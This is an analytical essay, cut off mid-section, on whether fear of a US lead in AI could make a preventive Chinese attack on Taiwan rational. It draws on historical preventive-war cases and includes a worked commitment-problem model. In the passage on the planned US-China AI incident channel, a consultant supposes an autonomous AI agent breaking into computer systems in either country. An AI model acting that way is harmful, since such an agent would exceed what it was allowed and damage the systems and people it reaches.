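# Preventive War Theory and a Feared US Lead in AI: When Striking First over Taiwan Would Be Rational for Beijing

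## Taiwan, the AI race and the shift in power Beijing might fear

In preventive war theory, a state that expects to grow weaker may choose to fight now, while its chances are still good. The idea that shifts in power cause wars goes back at least to Thucydides, and some scholars now apply it to artificial intelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) count war among the dangers of a US-Chinese race to build the most capable AI, partly because one side may come to fear that the balance of power is moving against it. If that fear led China to start a war, the most likely place would be Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms.

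### Taiwan's status and the American commitment

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, roughly 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast. Its formal name is still the Republic of China, after the government that lost a civil war to the Communists in 1949 and retreated there. On the mainland, the Communists founded the People's Republic of China, which has never governed Taiwan but regards it as part of its territory.

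Xi Jinping, China's president, treats unification as part of the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", which he wants complete by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi warned him that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. Sherry Hsiao, who recounts the warning in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, argues that Beijing would want the island regardless of the economic benefit. If she is right, AI affects when China might act but has little effect on whether it wants Taiwan.

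China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification "should be completely exhausted". That last condition is loose enough for Chinese leaders to invoke if they concluded that American power would soon put unification permanently out of reach, though its drafters did not have AI in mind.

The American position is less settled. The United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979, and it "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it. That year Congress also passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to keep the capacity to resist an attack on it. The act does not oblige any president to fight. Diplomats call this strategic ambiguity, and presidents have differed in how strongly they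 signal that they would defend Taiwan. Joe Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, and his staff said each time that policy had not changed.

Trump has moved in the opposite direction, or at least has left his terms open. Ningrong Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, writes that the White House treats a long-delayed $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as a bargaining chip with Beijing. The choice of verb also matters in the diplomacy. At the September 2026 summit in Washington, Xi asked the United States to "oppose" Taiwanese independence, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). In November, according to the Chinese account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), Trump replied with the weaker formula that the United States "does not support" it. That wording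 keeps Washington neutral on the outcome, whereas opposing independence would put it on Beijing's side.

American intervention would make an attack on Taiwan less likely to succeed and would increase China's losses. Because it is unclear whether the United States would intervene, Beijing has to guess at both the chance of success and the losses. Taiwan also matters to AI directly, because American companies depend on the island's factories for the advanced chips they use to train and run their systems.

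### The 2027 date

Much writing about Taiwan treats 2027, the centenary of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), as a deadline. *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027* (Ma and Hiciano, 2026) refers to years of speculation and reporting that Xi ordered the PLA to be ready by then for operations against the island. William Burns, then director of the CIA, spoke publicly of the order in 2023 but added that it did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

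An earlier American warning had already made the date familiar. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the threat to Taiwan would become manifest within six years. Commentators called this period the "Davidson Window", and the warning became more definite as they repeated it. In March 2026 Lingling Wei, in a Wall Street Journal newsletter that Mint republished, summarized it as a warning that China "would move on Taiwan by 2027".

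The word "window" is misleading here because it has two meanings. Davidson worried about a period of danger that opens because China is getting stronger. In preventive war theory, a window is the time in which a state can still fight on better terms than it expects to have later, and it closes because the attacker is getting weaker. If China becomes ready in 2027 and expects to be even readier in 2032, it has no preventive reason to hurry.

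In its *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), made up of the American spy agencies, judged that Beijing had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no "fixed timeline" for unification. The agencies expected Beijing to spend 2026 creating the conditions for unification short of conflict. They reported that Chinese officials themselves think an amphibious invasion would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. The agencies also judged that the PLA is making "steady but uneven progress" on the forces it would need to seize the island and to deter or defeat American intervention.

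People have interpreted the US finding that China does not plan to attack Taiwan in 2027 in opposite ways. The agencies appeared to walk back the previous year's Pentagon projection, according to The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026), and did not explain their reasoning in the public version. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) contrasted the finding with a widespread interpretation of Burns's remarks. The Washington Times (2026) reported that China experts considered the judgement faulty. Ann Kowalewski, in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, found nothing particularly surprising in it, since China has long said that it prefers peaceful means. Her reading looks like the better one, because China's military can be under orders to be ready by a date without China having decided to attack on that date. Most of the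 apparent reversal comes from commentators who had treated the order as a decision to attack.

Liu's evidence comes from Fujian, the Chinese province that faces Taiwan, where he grew up at a time when people expected war. He now finds an airport expanding there, three kilometres from Taiwanese-held Kinmen, and new high-speed rail lines along the coast. He takes this as a sign that Beijing plans for the long term, but concedes that it does not rule out conflict. The evidence is only suggestive, because runways and railways can also move troops. Beijing could also have a strategy without having set a date. Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution, whose book Wei discusses in the newsletter, describes a "campaign of exhaustion" that uses air incursions, cyberattacks and military presence close to the coast to make resistance so tiring that Taipei and Washington eventually give up.

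In March the agencies assessed Beijing's present intentions, in a document that mainly covers the year ahead. They listed some of the factors Beijing will weigh before using force: the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics, and whether the United States would fight. AI is not on the list, but they did not present the list as complete. A preventive war would follow from a change in what Chinese leaders expect, and a government that has no timetable now can set one later.

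### AGI, superintelligence and a decisive lead

What could change those expectations is a belief about where AI is going, and the vocabulary for that belief is slippery.

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues set the threshold at the level of the most competent humans, and note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. Because definitions vary so much, a general in Beijing would learn very little about the balance of forces from an announcement that some company had reached AGI.

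**Superintelligence** is AI far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice.

An **intelligence explosion** is a rapid rise in AI capability that results when AI systems improve AI systems. Each generation of AI does some of the engineering for the next, and does it better than the one before, so new generations arrive sooner or improve by more. The loop may extend to chip design and manufacture. Rendall and colleagues think the coding agents AI companies now use are arguably an early stage of this. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, which have their own timelines.

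The loop matters for the balance of power because it can turn a short head start into a large advantage in capability. A six-month lead is small while both sides improve slowly. But if the leader's systems improve more in those six months than in the previous ten years, the follower faces a much stronger opponent, even though it is still only six months behind.

A **decisive strategic advantage**, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead that lets one state secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. AI could make the United States richer and its forces more effective without giving it anything close to such a lead, and it is disputed whether AI could ever give one to any state. Much of the alarm about a war over Taiwan depends on assuming that AGI would automatically lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence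 to a decisive advantage.

The White House adds to the confusion by now calling AI as a whole "super intelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he says makes the intelligence sound fake. When American officials speak of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, they mean talks about AI in general.

### The two countries in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI, but estimates of the lead vary considerably. Hsiao reports a general belief that it is months rather than years, but adds that its true size is hard to assess. He thinks China has appeared to narrow the gap since May. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump's claim in September that "we're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half".

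He was speaking at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The two leaders agreed there to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese release in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also put the next round in November. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

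The planned US-China AI incident channel is meant for accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. The channel might stop Beijing from mistaking a runaway program for an American attack. But it would not reduce any American lead in AI that Beijing feared, and Trump ruled out sharing the technology, saying, "I'm not looking to open it up."

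In November, the United States and China continued to discuss AI safety while disputing access to chips. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections. Three days later, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for joint work to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes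 linger*. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### Attack or wait

Beijing currently appears to be seeking time, which suggests that it expects its position to improve rather than weaken. The American agencies write that Chinese leaders reduce tension with Washington when doing so will "buy time to strengthen" their position, and that they aim to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) gives a similar account of the May summit, in which Xi's warnings about Taiwan largely repeated old ones and his larger aim appeared to be time and strategic space.

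A feared American lead in AI could reverse that expectation, possibly as a side effect of policies meant to keep the peace. Freymann wants the United States and its allies to hold a decisive lead in semiconductors and AI to help deter an attack on Taiwan. If Chinese leaders thought such a lead was coming and could not be undone, they might have a reason to attack before it arrived.

Whether a US lead in AI would give Beijing a motive for preventive war depends on how large the lead is, how fast it grows and how long it lasts. It might improve American forces a little or transform them. It might build up over eighteen months, or over fifteen years, which would give China time to adapt. China might copy the relevant systems within a year, and could then wait for the danger to pass. Chinese leaders would also have to detect the shift, or think they had, while there was still time to act. They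 could overestimate or underestimate it, since some Americans put the gap at months and others at two years.

While waiting, Beijing could keep up its pressure on Taiwan, build its own AI industry and bargain with Washington. A war would have to serve Beijing better than all of that. What size, speed, duration and visibility of a US gain, and what beliefs, would make attacking over Taiwan a better choice for Beijing than waiting?

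## What preventive war is, and when states have fought one

An attack on Taiwan would be a preventive war only if Beijing attacked because it expected to be weaker later. In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy defines the term as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. Leaders who adopt it fear that decline will bring less leverage in negotiations, growing demands from a stronger rival, and perhaps a war on worse terms. Levy calls this reasoning "better now than later".

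He prefers the term "preventive motive" to "preventive war" because wars usually have more than one cause. "Preventive war" would clearly fit a war that fear of decline was enough to cause by itself, but he can think of no example. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because Egypt had bought Czech weapons the year before and would soon be stronger. But Israel also had a secret agreement with Britain and France to attack together, and it probably would not have attacked alone. Fear of a US lead in AI would likewise add to the motives Beijing already has for attacking Taiwan.

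### Wars that look preventive but are not

One way to tell preventive war from other wars is to ask whether the attacker would still attack if it expected to be just as strong in ten years. If it would, fear of decline is not its main reason for attacking.

A state starts a pre-emptive war because an enemy attack seems imminent. If China fired missiles at American air bases in Japan because it believed that bombers were about to take off, it would not be acting on the long-term balance of power. According to Levy, a state that pre-empts does not want war but thinks it has no choice, whereas a state that acts preventively wants to fight soon to avoid a worse war later.

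In an opportunistic war, a state attacks because it is strong enough to win, not because it expects to decline. Most warnings about 2027 describe a war of this kind. An opportunistic war is harder to distinguish from a preventive one when the opportunity is temporary. If another war tied down American forces, Beijing would have a reason to hurry, but only because the distraction would end, not because the United States would have become any stronger.

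China might also fight to stop Taiwan from declaring independence, and it would probably do so whether it expected to rise or to decline. In Levy's account, a preventive war is mainly about power, and the particular dispute is secondary. Other scholars define the term more broadly. Jonathan Renshon includes any action to forestall a grave threat to national security, even a loss of prestige, and a war against Taiwanese independence could easily qualify. Levy objects that such definitions are too broad to help much in explaining why wars start. His narrower definition also suits the question about AI better, because a feared American lead would be a shift in power, unlike a declaration of independence.

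### Windows and declining powers

Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), distinguishes two kinds of window. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack successfully, and a window of vulnerability is a growing weakness in a state's defence. The same shift in power often produces both, but American advances in AI might ruin China's chances of taking Taiwan without making the Chinese mainland any less safe. Losing the chance to take Taiwan would give Beijing a weaker reason for a desperate gamble than a threat to the state's survival would. Van Evera also thinks that leaders often see windows that do not exist.

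Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the states which start major wars are typically dominant military powers that fear a deep decline, because a rising state has good reason to wait and a weak one has little chance of winning. He also thinks the number of great powers matters. When there are several, a state that exhausts itself against one rival is exposed to the others, so it needs a large military advantage before it will risk a major war. When there are only two, a state may risk one even if it is only roughly as strong as its rival.

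China fits this theory only in part. It is not the dominant military power, although this may matter less if it is strong enough in the waters around Taiwan. The theory also requires less military superiority in a world with two leading powers. Copeland expects leaders to see decline as hardest to reverse when their state is militarily strong but economically weak. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector, which should give its leaders some hope of catching up.

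Scholars used to worry that the United States, as the declining power, would have a motive to strike China. Kocher warned in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* of a conflict as China's economy overtook the American one. He also classed the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive. A large American lead in AI would make China the declining power with a motive to strike.

Levy expects a declining state's motive for preventive war to be stronger when the coming shift in power is large and looks permanent, and when its leaders think the rival will exploit its new strength. He thinks the motive is probably also stronger when the shift is fast, because that leaves less time to build up arms, find allies or reach an accommodation. But Levy also quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death", and leaders have to weigh the motive against the losses they would suffer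 by fighting now and the chance of defeat.

### Germany in 1914

German military leaders before the First World War feared Russia. The Russian army was growing, and Russia was building railways, partly with French money, that would bring its troops to the German border faster. Both programmes were due to finish around 1917. According to Levy, the generals were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought alone, but they doubted that they could beat Russia and France together after 1917. They planned to defeat France before Russia completed its slow mobilization, and faster railways would have made that plan unworkable.

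There is strong evidence that the German army had a preventive motive. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". According to a later recollection by Gottlieb von Jagow, then the foreign secretary, Moltke urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war.

The evidence for a preventive motive is weaker for Germany's civilian government. The July 1914 crisis began with the assassination of the Austrian heir, and Berlin wanted to save Austria-Hungary, its one reliable great-power ally. The historian Fritz Fischer concluded that German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise, and that they let Russia mobilize first so that it would take the blame. Other historians think Berlin gambled that the war would stay in the Balkans, and lost. Even if they are right, the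 belief that Germany would be worse off in 1917 made the gamble easier to accept.

### Japan in 1941

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, which in practice ended American oil sales to Japan. Japan had bought most of its oil from America and had reserves for roughly two years. Congress had voted in 1940 for an enormous expansion of the US Navy, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944.

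Japanese leaders discussed these figures at length in the autumn, and they clearly feared decline. The oil embargo made the decision urgent, because each month of negotiation used up fuel that the fleet would need. But they also had other motives. Japan had been fighting to conquer China since 1937, and Washington wanted it to withdraw. Japan could probably have regained access to oil by giving up its conquests, but it chose war, partly to keep them and partly to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. American export controls on advanced chips can be compared to the embargo, although a chip shortage would not immobilize the Chinese navy.

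Levy treats Japan, which attacked the United States and lost, as an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely launch preventive wars against stronger ones. He explains it partly by psychology. People tend to take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and leaders in a crisis often conclude that all their options are bad. Of the historical cases, Japan's is the closest to that of a China that feared American AI, because Japan was already the weaker side as it declined.

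### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would acquire a nuclear weapon. Levy regards crossing the nuclear threshold as the clearest example of a limited shift in power that can provoke an attack, since one new capability may change the balance even if the rival remains weaker in everything else. Israel also had a deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was running would have risked spreading radioactive material.

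Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced afterwards that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, which is about as openly as governments ever state a preventive motive. Critics at the time pointed to the Israeli election three weeks after the raid, which may have affected the timing. Conditions were also unusually good for Israel, because Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate, and Israel could reach the target in one raid.

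The raid was a limited strike and did not lead to war. It achieved less than Begin hoped, since Iraq then pursued the bomb in secret with a larger programme. Levy notes that a preventive strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Israel nonetheless struck a Syrian facility in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States both bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

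### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

The United States has twice considered attacking a rival great power to keep it from becoming a nuclear threat, and both times it held back.

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and everyone expected the Soviet Union to build its own. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* compares the US position with being first to superintelligence, because the United States knew its lead would be short. Senior officers argued for striking while the lead lasted. In September 1950, the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war that month.

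President Eisenhower took the idea more seriously than his later reputation suggests. In a memorandum of September 1953, he wondered whether the United States might owe it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. He decided against it, and his administration's policy papers soon ruled out preventive war. The likely number of deaths weighed heavily with him, and pimpale quotes him as saying that there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Western Europe was also exposed to the Soviet army, so the United States could have lost its allies even if an attack on the bomb sites had succeeded.

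A decade later the Kennedy administration studied ways to stop China from getting the bomb. In 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about joint or separate action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Officials had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance much and that China could rebuild whatever American bombers destroyed.

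The two decisions are only a partial guide to what Beijing would do. Levy finds it plausible, though untested, that democracies are more constrained than other states in starting preventive wars, because their publics may object and a war hurts their leaders politically at once. Chinese leaders do not stand for election, but they would have to contend with an American nuclear arsenal far larger than the Soviet Union's in 1950.

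### What the statistics add

Historians can show that leaders feared decline before particular wars, but we cannot conclude from those wars alone that such fears make war more likely, because leaders may have had the same fears in many years of peace.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, used a statistical model to predict each state's future power and treated the predictions as a stand-in for what leaders expected. Across pairs of states, when one state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it. This finding supports the theory, and the method improves on studies that measure only the power states have already gained. But these are still estimates of what leaders expected, and a leader who believed in an intelligence explosion would probably expect something very different from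 what past trends predict.

A related difficulty, Levy argues, is that the standard data measure the size of armies, economies and populations, which mostly change gradually. They miss sudden changes such as a technological breakthrough, an arms sale or the completion of a railway, and several of the best-known motives for preventive war came from changes like these.

Robert Schub's *Unfair Fights* examines how the declining state's initial relative strength affects the chance of preventive conflict. Schub studied 113 cases in which a state faced a rival with a nuclear programme, and 16 shifts in capability among major powers. He measured relative strength by military spending and used a regression designed for rare events. The estimated chance of preventive conflict was 16 per cent for a roughly equal pair, Egypt and Iraq, and 21 percentage points higher for a very unequal pair, the United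 States and Iraq.

Schub concludes that the risk is greatest when a dominant power confronts a weak but rising state, and that shifts between near-equals are not especially dangerous. He regards this as good news for the United States and China. His finding is also somewhat reassuring about AI, because China is not a dominant power facing a weak United States. But most of his cases concern nuclear programmes, and none involves a technology that could transform every part of a rival's military and economy at once.

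In the formal model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt*, the most dangerous shifts in power are the less probable but more extreme ones. If that is right, a small chance of a decisive American lead in AI could be more dangerous than near-certainty of a modest one. This result comes only from the model. The article's historical test, on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, concerns a separate claim about interest rates on government debt.

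### China's own uses of force

The most relevant evidence about Beijing comes from *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008) by M. Taylor Fravel, a specialist on the Chinese military. Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949. China used force in six and offered concessions in 17.

Fravel argues that China tends to fight when its bargaining power in a dispute is declining. He defines bargaining power as how much of the disputed land China holds and how well its forces can operate across the whole area against the other side. This kind of decline is narrower than the general decline that interests Levy and Copeland, because a country can be rising in the world while its position in a particular dispute gets worse.

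China used force 16 times in the six disputes up to 2005, including five times over Taiwan. In the summer of 1954 the United States was arming Taiwan and discussing a defence treaty with it. At a Politburo meeting that July, Mao called for measures to "destroy the possibility" of a treaty, and in September Chinese artillery began shelling Kinmen. Washington and Taipei signed the treaty in December anyway. China shelled Kinmen again in 1958, after learning that the United States would base nuclear-capable missiles on Taiwan, although Fravel accepts that Mao's need to rally support for the Great Leap Forward explains the exact timing. In 1995 and 1996 China held missile tests near Taiwan as democratization there increased support for independence. China did not use force over Taiwan when its position in the dispute was stable or improving.

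Fravel finds that China reacts most strongly where its claim is already weak and its opponent powerful. China holds almost none of the territory it disputes with Taiwan, so by this pattern a feared American lead in AI would be worrying. Better American forces in the western Pacific would be the kind of change that has preceded China's use of force.

Fravel's choice of cases limits how far that conclusion applies. He counts seizures of disputed land, but includes other operations only if they involved at least a battalion or its naval equivalent. He leaves out two of the largest wars the People's Republic has fought: the 1979 invasion of Vietnam, because China's main aim was not territory, and the Korean War, because it was not a territorial dispute. Most of the remaining cases are small. He estimates that China used force to take less than 3 per cent of the land it has contested. In the dispute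 over Taiwan, it shelled or captured minor islands and fired missiles into the sea, mainly to signal resolve, but never attempted an invasion. On this record, a China alarmed by American AI would be more likely to start a crisis than to try to conquer Taiwan.

Several cases also fit the theory poorly. Fravel says that a weakening claim does not explain China's assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the early 1980s, which account for three of the 16 uses of force. He also says that China's reasons for occupying Mischief Reef in 1994 are unclear. The missile tests of 1995 and 1996 fit his theory but not Levy's definition, because Beijing was reacting mainly to politics in Taiwan and Washington rather than to a shift in military power.

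Ketian Zhang (2019), by contrast, finds that China used military coercion in the South China Sea in the 1990s, refrained from coercion between 2000 and 2006, and then returned mostly to non-military pressure, even though its forces had become much stronger. So even when China feels challenged, it still chooses among ways of responding. Fravel's later work is consistent with this. *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (Fravel 2016) again traces escalation to a weak Chinese position, this time after Japan bought three of the disputed islands in 2012, but the dispute had settled down by late 2013 without a war.

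### Feared shifts that passed without war

No one has a reliable figure for how often states fear a shift in power and then let it happen. Schub estimates the chance of preventive conflict at about 37 per cent even for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq, which makes peace more likely than war. Nine states have built nuclear weapons since the United States did, and none of them had to fight a preventive war while doing so.

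Larger shifts have also passed peacefully. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century. In 1936 Germany was already rearming, but Britain and France chose not to fight when it sent troops into the Rhineland. Three years later they had to fight a stronger Germany. Levy reports evidence that Britain expected the German advantage of the 1930s to be temporary.

It is hard to say why a particular war did not happen, because inaction usually has several sufficient explanations at once, as Fravel observes in his article on the Senkaku Islands. American leaders in 1964, for instance, may have held back because the Chinese arsenal would be small, because they feared escalation or because an election was seven weeks away. The cases are also not a random sample, a problem Fearon (2002) warns of wherever states choose whether a case arises. A state that expects an attack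 may slow or hide its rise, so the most dangerous shifts may never appear in the data.

There are also few precedents for the kind of change that an intelligence explosion might bring, because large and rapid economic shifts are "exceedingly rare", according to Monteiro and Debs (2018) in *An Economic Theory of War*. Burdette and Demelash (2025) therefore had to work from scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judge the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms.

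Kim and Morrow argue that when both sides can see a shift in power coming, the declining state can gradually grant the rising state's demands, so grievances never grow large enough to cause a major war. The concessions have to keep pace with the shift, which is much easier over thirty years than over two.

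## The commitment problem, with a worked example

Gradual concessions to a rising state are a kind of deal, and theorists of war have long asked why states sometimes fail to make one. The standard answer comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon starts from the fact that fighting kills people and costs money, so two states that go to war over something end up with less between them than they had before. Both would do better to agree in advance on the division they expect a war to produce and avoid the losses. An explanation of a war therefore has to show both what a state had to gain by fighting and why it could not get as much by agreement.

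The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that control over Taiwan's future is worth 1 a year, and that Beijing and Washington can share it. Each year's benefits count for 0.9 as much as the previous year's, so permanent full control is worth 10. Suppose also that a war would permanently give the winner full control, that Beijing would have a 50% chance of winning, and that each side would lose 1 by fighting. War is then worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each side. The two sides have 10 to divide if they keep the peace, but war is worth only 8 to them in total. The difference of 2 is the bargaining surplus, and both sides prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 4 to a war.

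The two governments already share Taiwan in the sense that they divide influence over it, bargaining over American arms sales, official visits and how far Taipei may go towards formal independence. In this example, Beijing would attack today, even with no shift in power coming, if peace gave it less than 0.4 of the stake a year. Since it has not attacked, either it values the present arrangement at more than that, perhaps because the arrangement keeps unification possible, or it expects a war to go worse than the example assumes.

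Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fail to agree. They may hide their real strength or resolve to get better terms, which matters for AI because outsiders cannot easily measure a country's AI capabilities. Or they may find a deal that both prefer to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it. He argues that this second reason, the commitment problem, causes preventive war.

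### Why Washington's promise would not hold

Suppose AI is about to make American forces much stronger. Beijing would accept today's division of influence over Taiwan if it could count on keeping it, and Washington, which would also rather not fight, might sincerely offer to preserve it. But a year later Washington could demand more, and Beijing would have to give way because it would probably lose a war. No court could hold Washington to the earlier terms. Beijing can foresee this, so the offer does not reassure it.

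This can happen even if neither side is malicious or mistaken. In Fearon's model, the two states understand each other's aims perfectly and agree about who is stronger. The declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, not because it expects an invasion. This fits the Taiwan case, since the United States is very unlikely to invade a nuclear-armed China. Beijing would have more reason to fear a settlement in which Taiwan became formally independent, or hosted American bases, and China could do nothing about it.

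Fearon applies the argument to 1914. Russia had good reason to promise restraint in the Balkans, to keep Germany and Austria-Hungary from attacking while they still had the advantage. But everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push harder there whatever its leaders had intended, so the promise was not worth making.

Beijing has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, Washington would gain nothing by demanding them, and Beijing would not need to attack now. China's Anti-Secession Law looks a little like an attempt to do this. But Beijing decides when the law's conditions for using force are met, and a weaker China would be tempted to decide that they were not.

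### How large a shift rules out any deal

Small shifts do not cause war in this way, because the rising state can compensate the declining one. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for when compensation fails. Neither side will accept less than it could secure by fighting, and the amount the rising side could secure grows as it gets stronger. War follows when that amount grows in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus. Powell shows that the same condition explains several models of coups and civil wars as well as preventive war.

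For Taiwan, the condition follows in a few steps. Let p be Beijing's chance of winning now, Δ the fall in that chance by next year, and δ the weight of next year relative to this one. The war costs are c_B for Beijing and c_U for Washington. Full control for ever is worth 1/(1−δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9. If Beijing attacks now, it can expect

p/(1−δ) − c_B.

If Beijing waits, Washington's chance of winning next year is 1 − p + Δ. Washington can therefore secure the following amount by fighting then, and will not settle for less:

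(1−p+Δ)/(1−δ) − c_U.

The best peace Beijing can hope for gives it everything else. It would have the whole stake this year, and from next year whatever Washington could not secure by force. The value of that peace today is

1/(1−δ) − δ[(1−p+Δ)/(1−δ) − c_U].

Beijing attacks if war now is worth more than this. Setting the two expressions against each other and simplifying gives

**δΔ/(1−δ) > (1−p) + c_B + δc_U.**

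The left side is the value today of the winning chances that Beijing loses for good by waiting. The right side is the most it can gain by waiting. Beijing avoids its own war costs, and it may also extract what Washington would concede next year to avoid a war. The term 1 − p is this year's gain, because the best peace would give Beijing the whole stake, whereas a war would give it only p of the stake on average.

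Suppose Beijing's chance of winning falls from 0.5 today to 0.05 next year, so Δ is 0.45, and war costs each side 1. Washington could secure 4 by fighting today or 8.5 by fighting next year, which is worth 7.65 today. The difference of 3.65 is larger than the bargaining surplus of 2, so Powell's condition for war is met. Beijing gets 4 by attacking and at most 10 − 7.65 = 2.35 by waiting. If its chance fell by only 0.2, Beijing could get up to 4.6 from peace, which is more than it gets by attacking, so a deal could hold.

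The threshold depends heavily on the cost of war. The table keeps δ at 0.9 and p at 0.5. Its middle column comes from the inequality, and its last column assumes that Washington would bargain harder after the shift.

| War costs to each side | Fall in Beijing's chance beyond which no deal works | Fall beyond which Beijing attacks if Washington takes the whole surplus next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
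| 2 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.69 (impossible) | 0.09 |

With costs of 3 each, the threshold is 0.69, but Beijing has only 0.5 to lose. Even if China were about to lose all hope of victory, a deal would still be possible, because war would hurt Washington and it would give something up to avoid one. This result assumes that winning stays costly for the United States, but AI might lower c_U, Washington's cost after the shift. If the United States could win next year at no cost, while a war now still cost Beijing 3, the threshold would drop from 0.69 to 0.39.

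The last column follows Fearon's original model, in which the rising state sets the terms once it is strong and leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting. This makes the threshold very low, and higher war costs barely raise it. Beijing saves the cost of a war by waiting, but Washington then demands so much that Beijing ends up no better off than if it had fought next year. With costs of 1, a fall of between 0.07 and 0.27 leads to war or peace depending on how much a stronger Washington would leave for Beijing. A fall of more than 0.27 leads to war however much Washington would leave.

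The inequality is therefore a demanding test, because Beijing may attack even if a shift fails it. If a shift passes, Beijing attacks whatever Washington offers. The test also makes peace look easier to keep than it is, because it assumes that Washington could hand Beijing the whole stake for a year. Taiwan has its own government and voters, and Washington cannot give it away. If Beijing could get only half the stake this year, the threshold at costs of 1 would fall from 0.27 to 0.21.

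Patience makes war more likely. With costs of 1, raising δ to 0.95 lowers the threshold to about 0.13, because lasting control of the stake is worth more and the costs of war matter less by comparison. Lowering δ to 0.8 raises the threshold above 0.5, so no shift is large enough. A leader who mainly wants to get through the next few years has little reason to fight over what happens in the 2040s, but one who thinks about the party's place in history has more.

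Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. If a state has to pay heavily every year to deter its rival, it may prefer one war that removes the threat. An expensive arms race in military AI could give Beijing this motive even if it kept up with the United States.

### One sudden fall or five small ones

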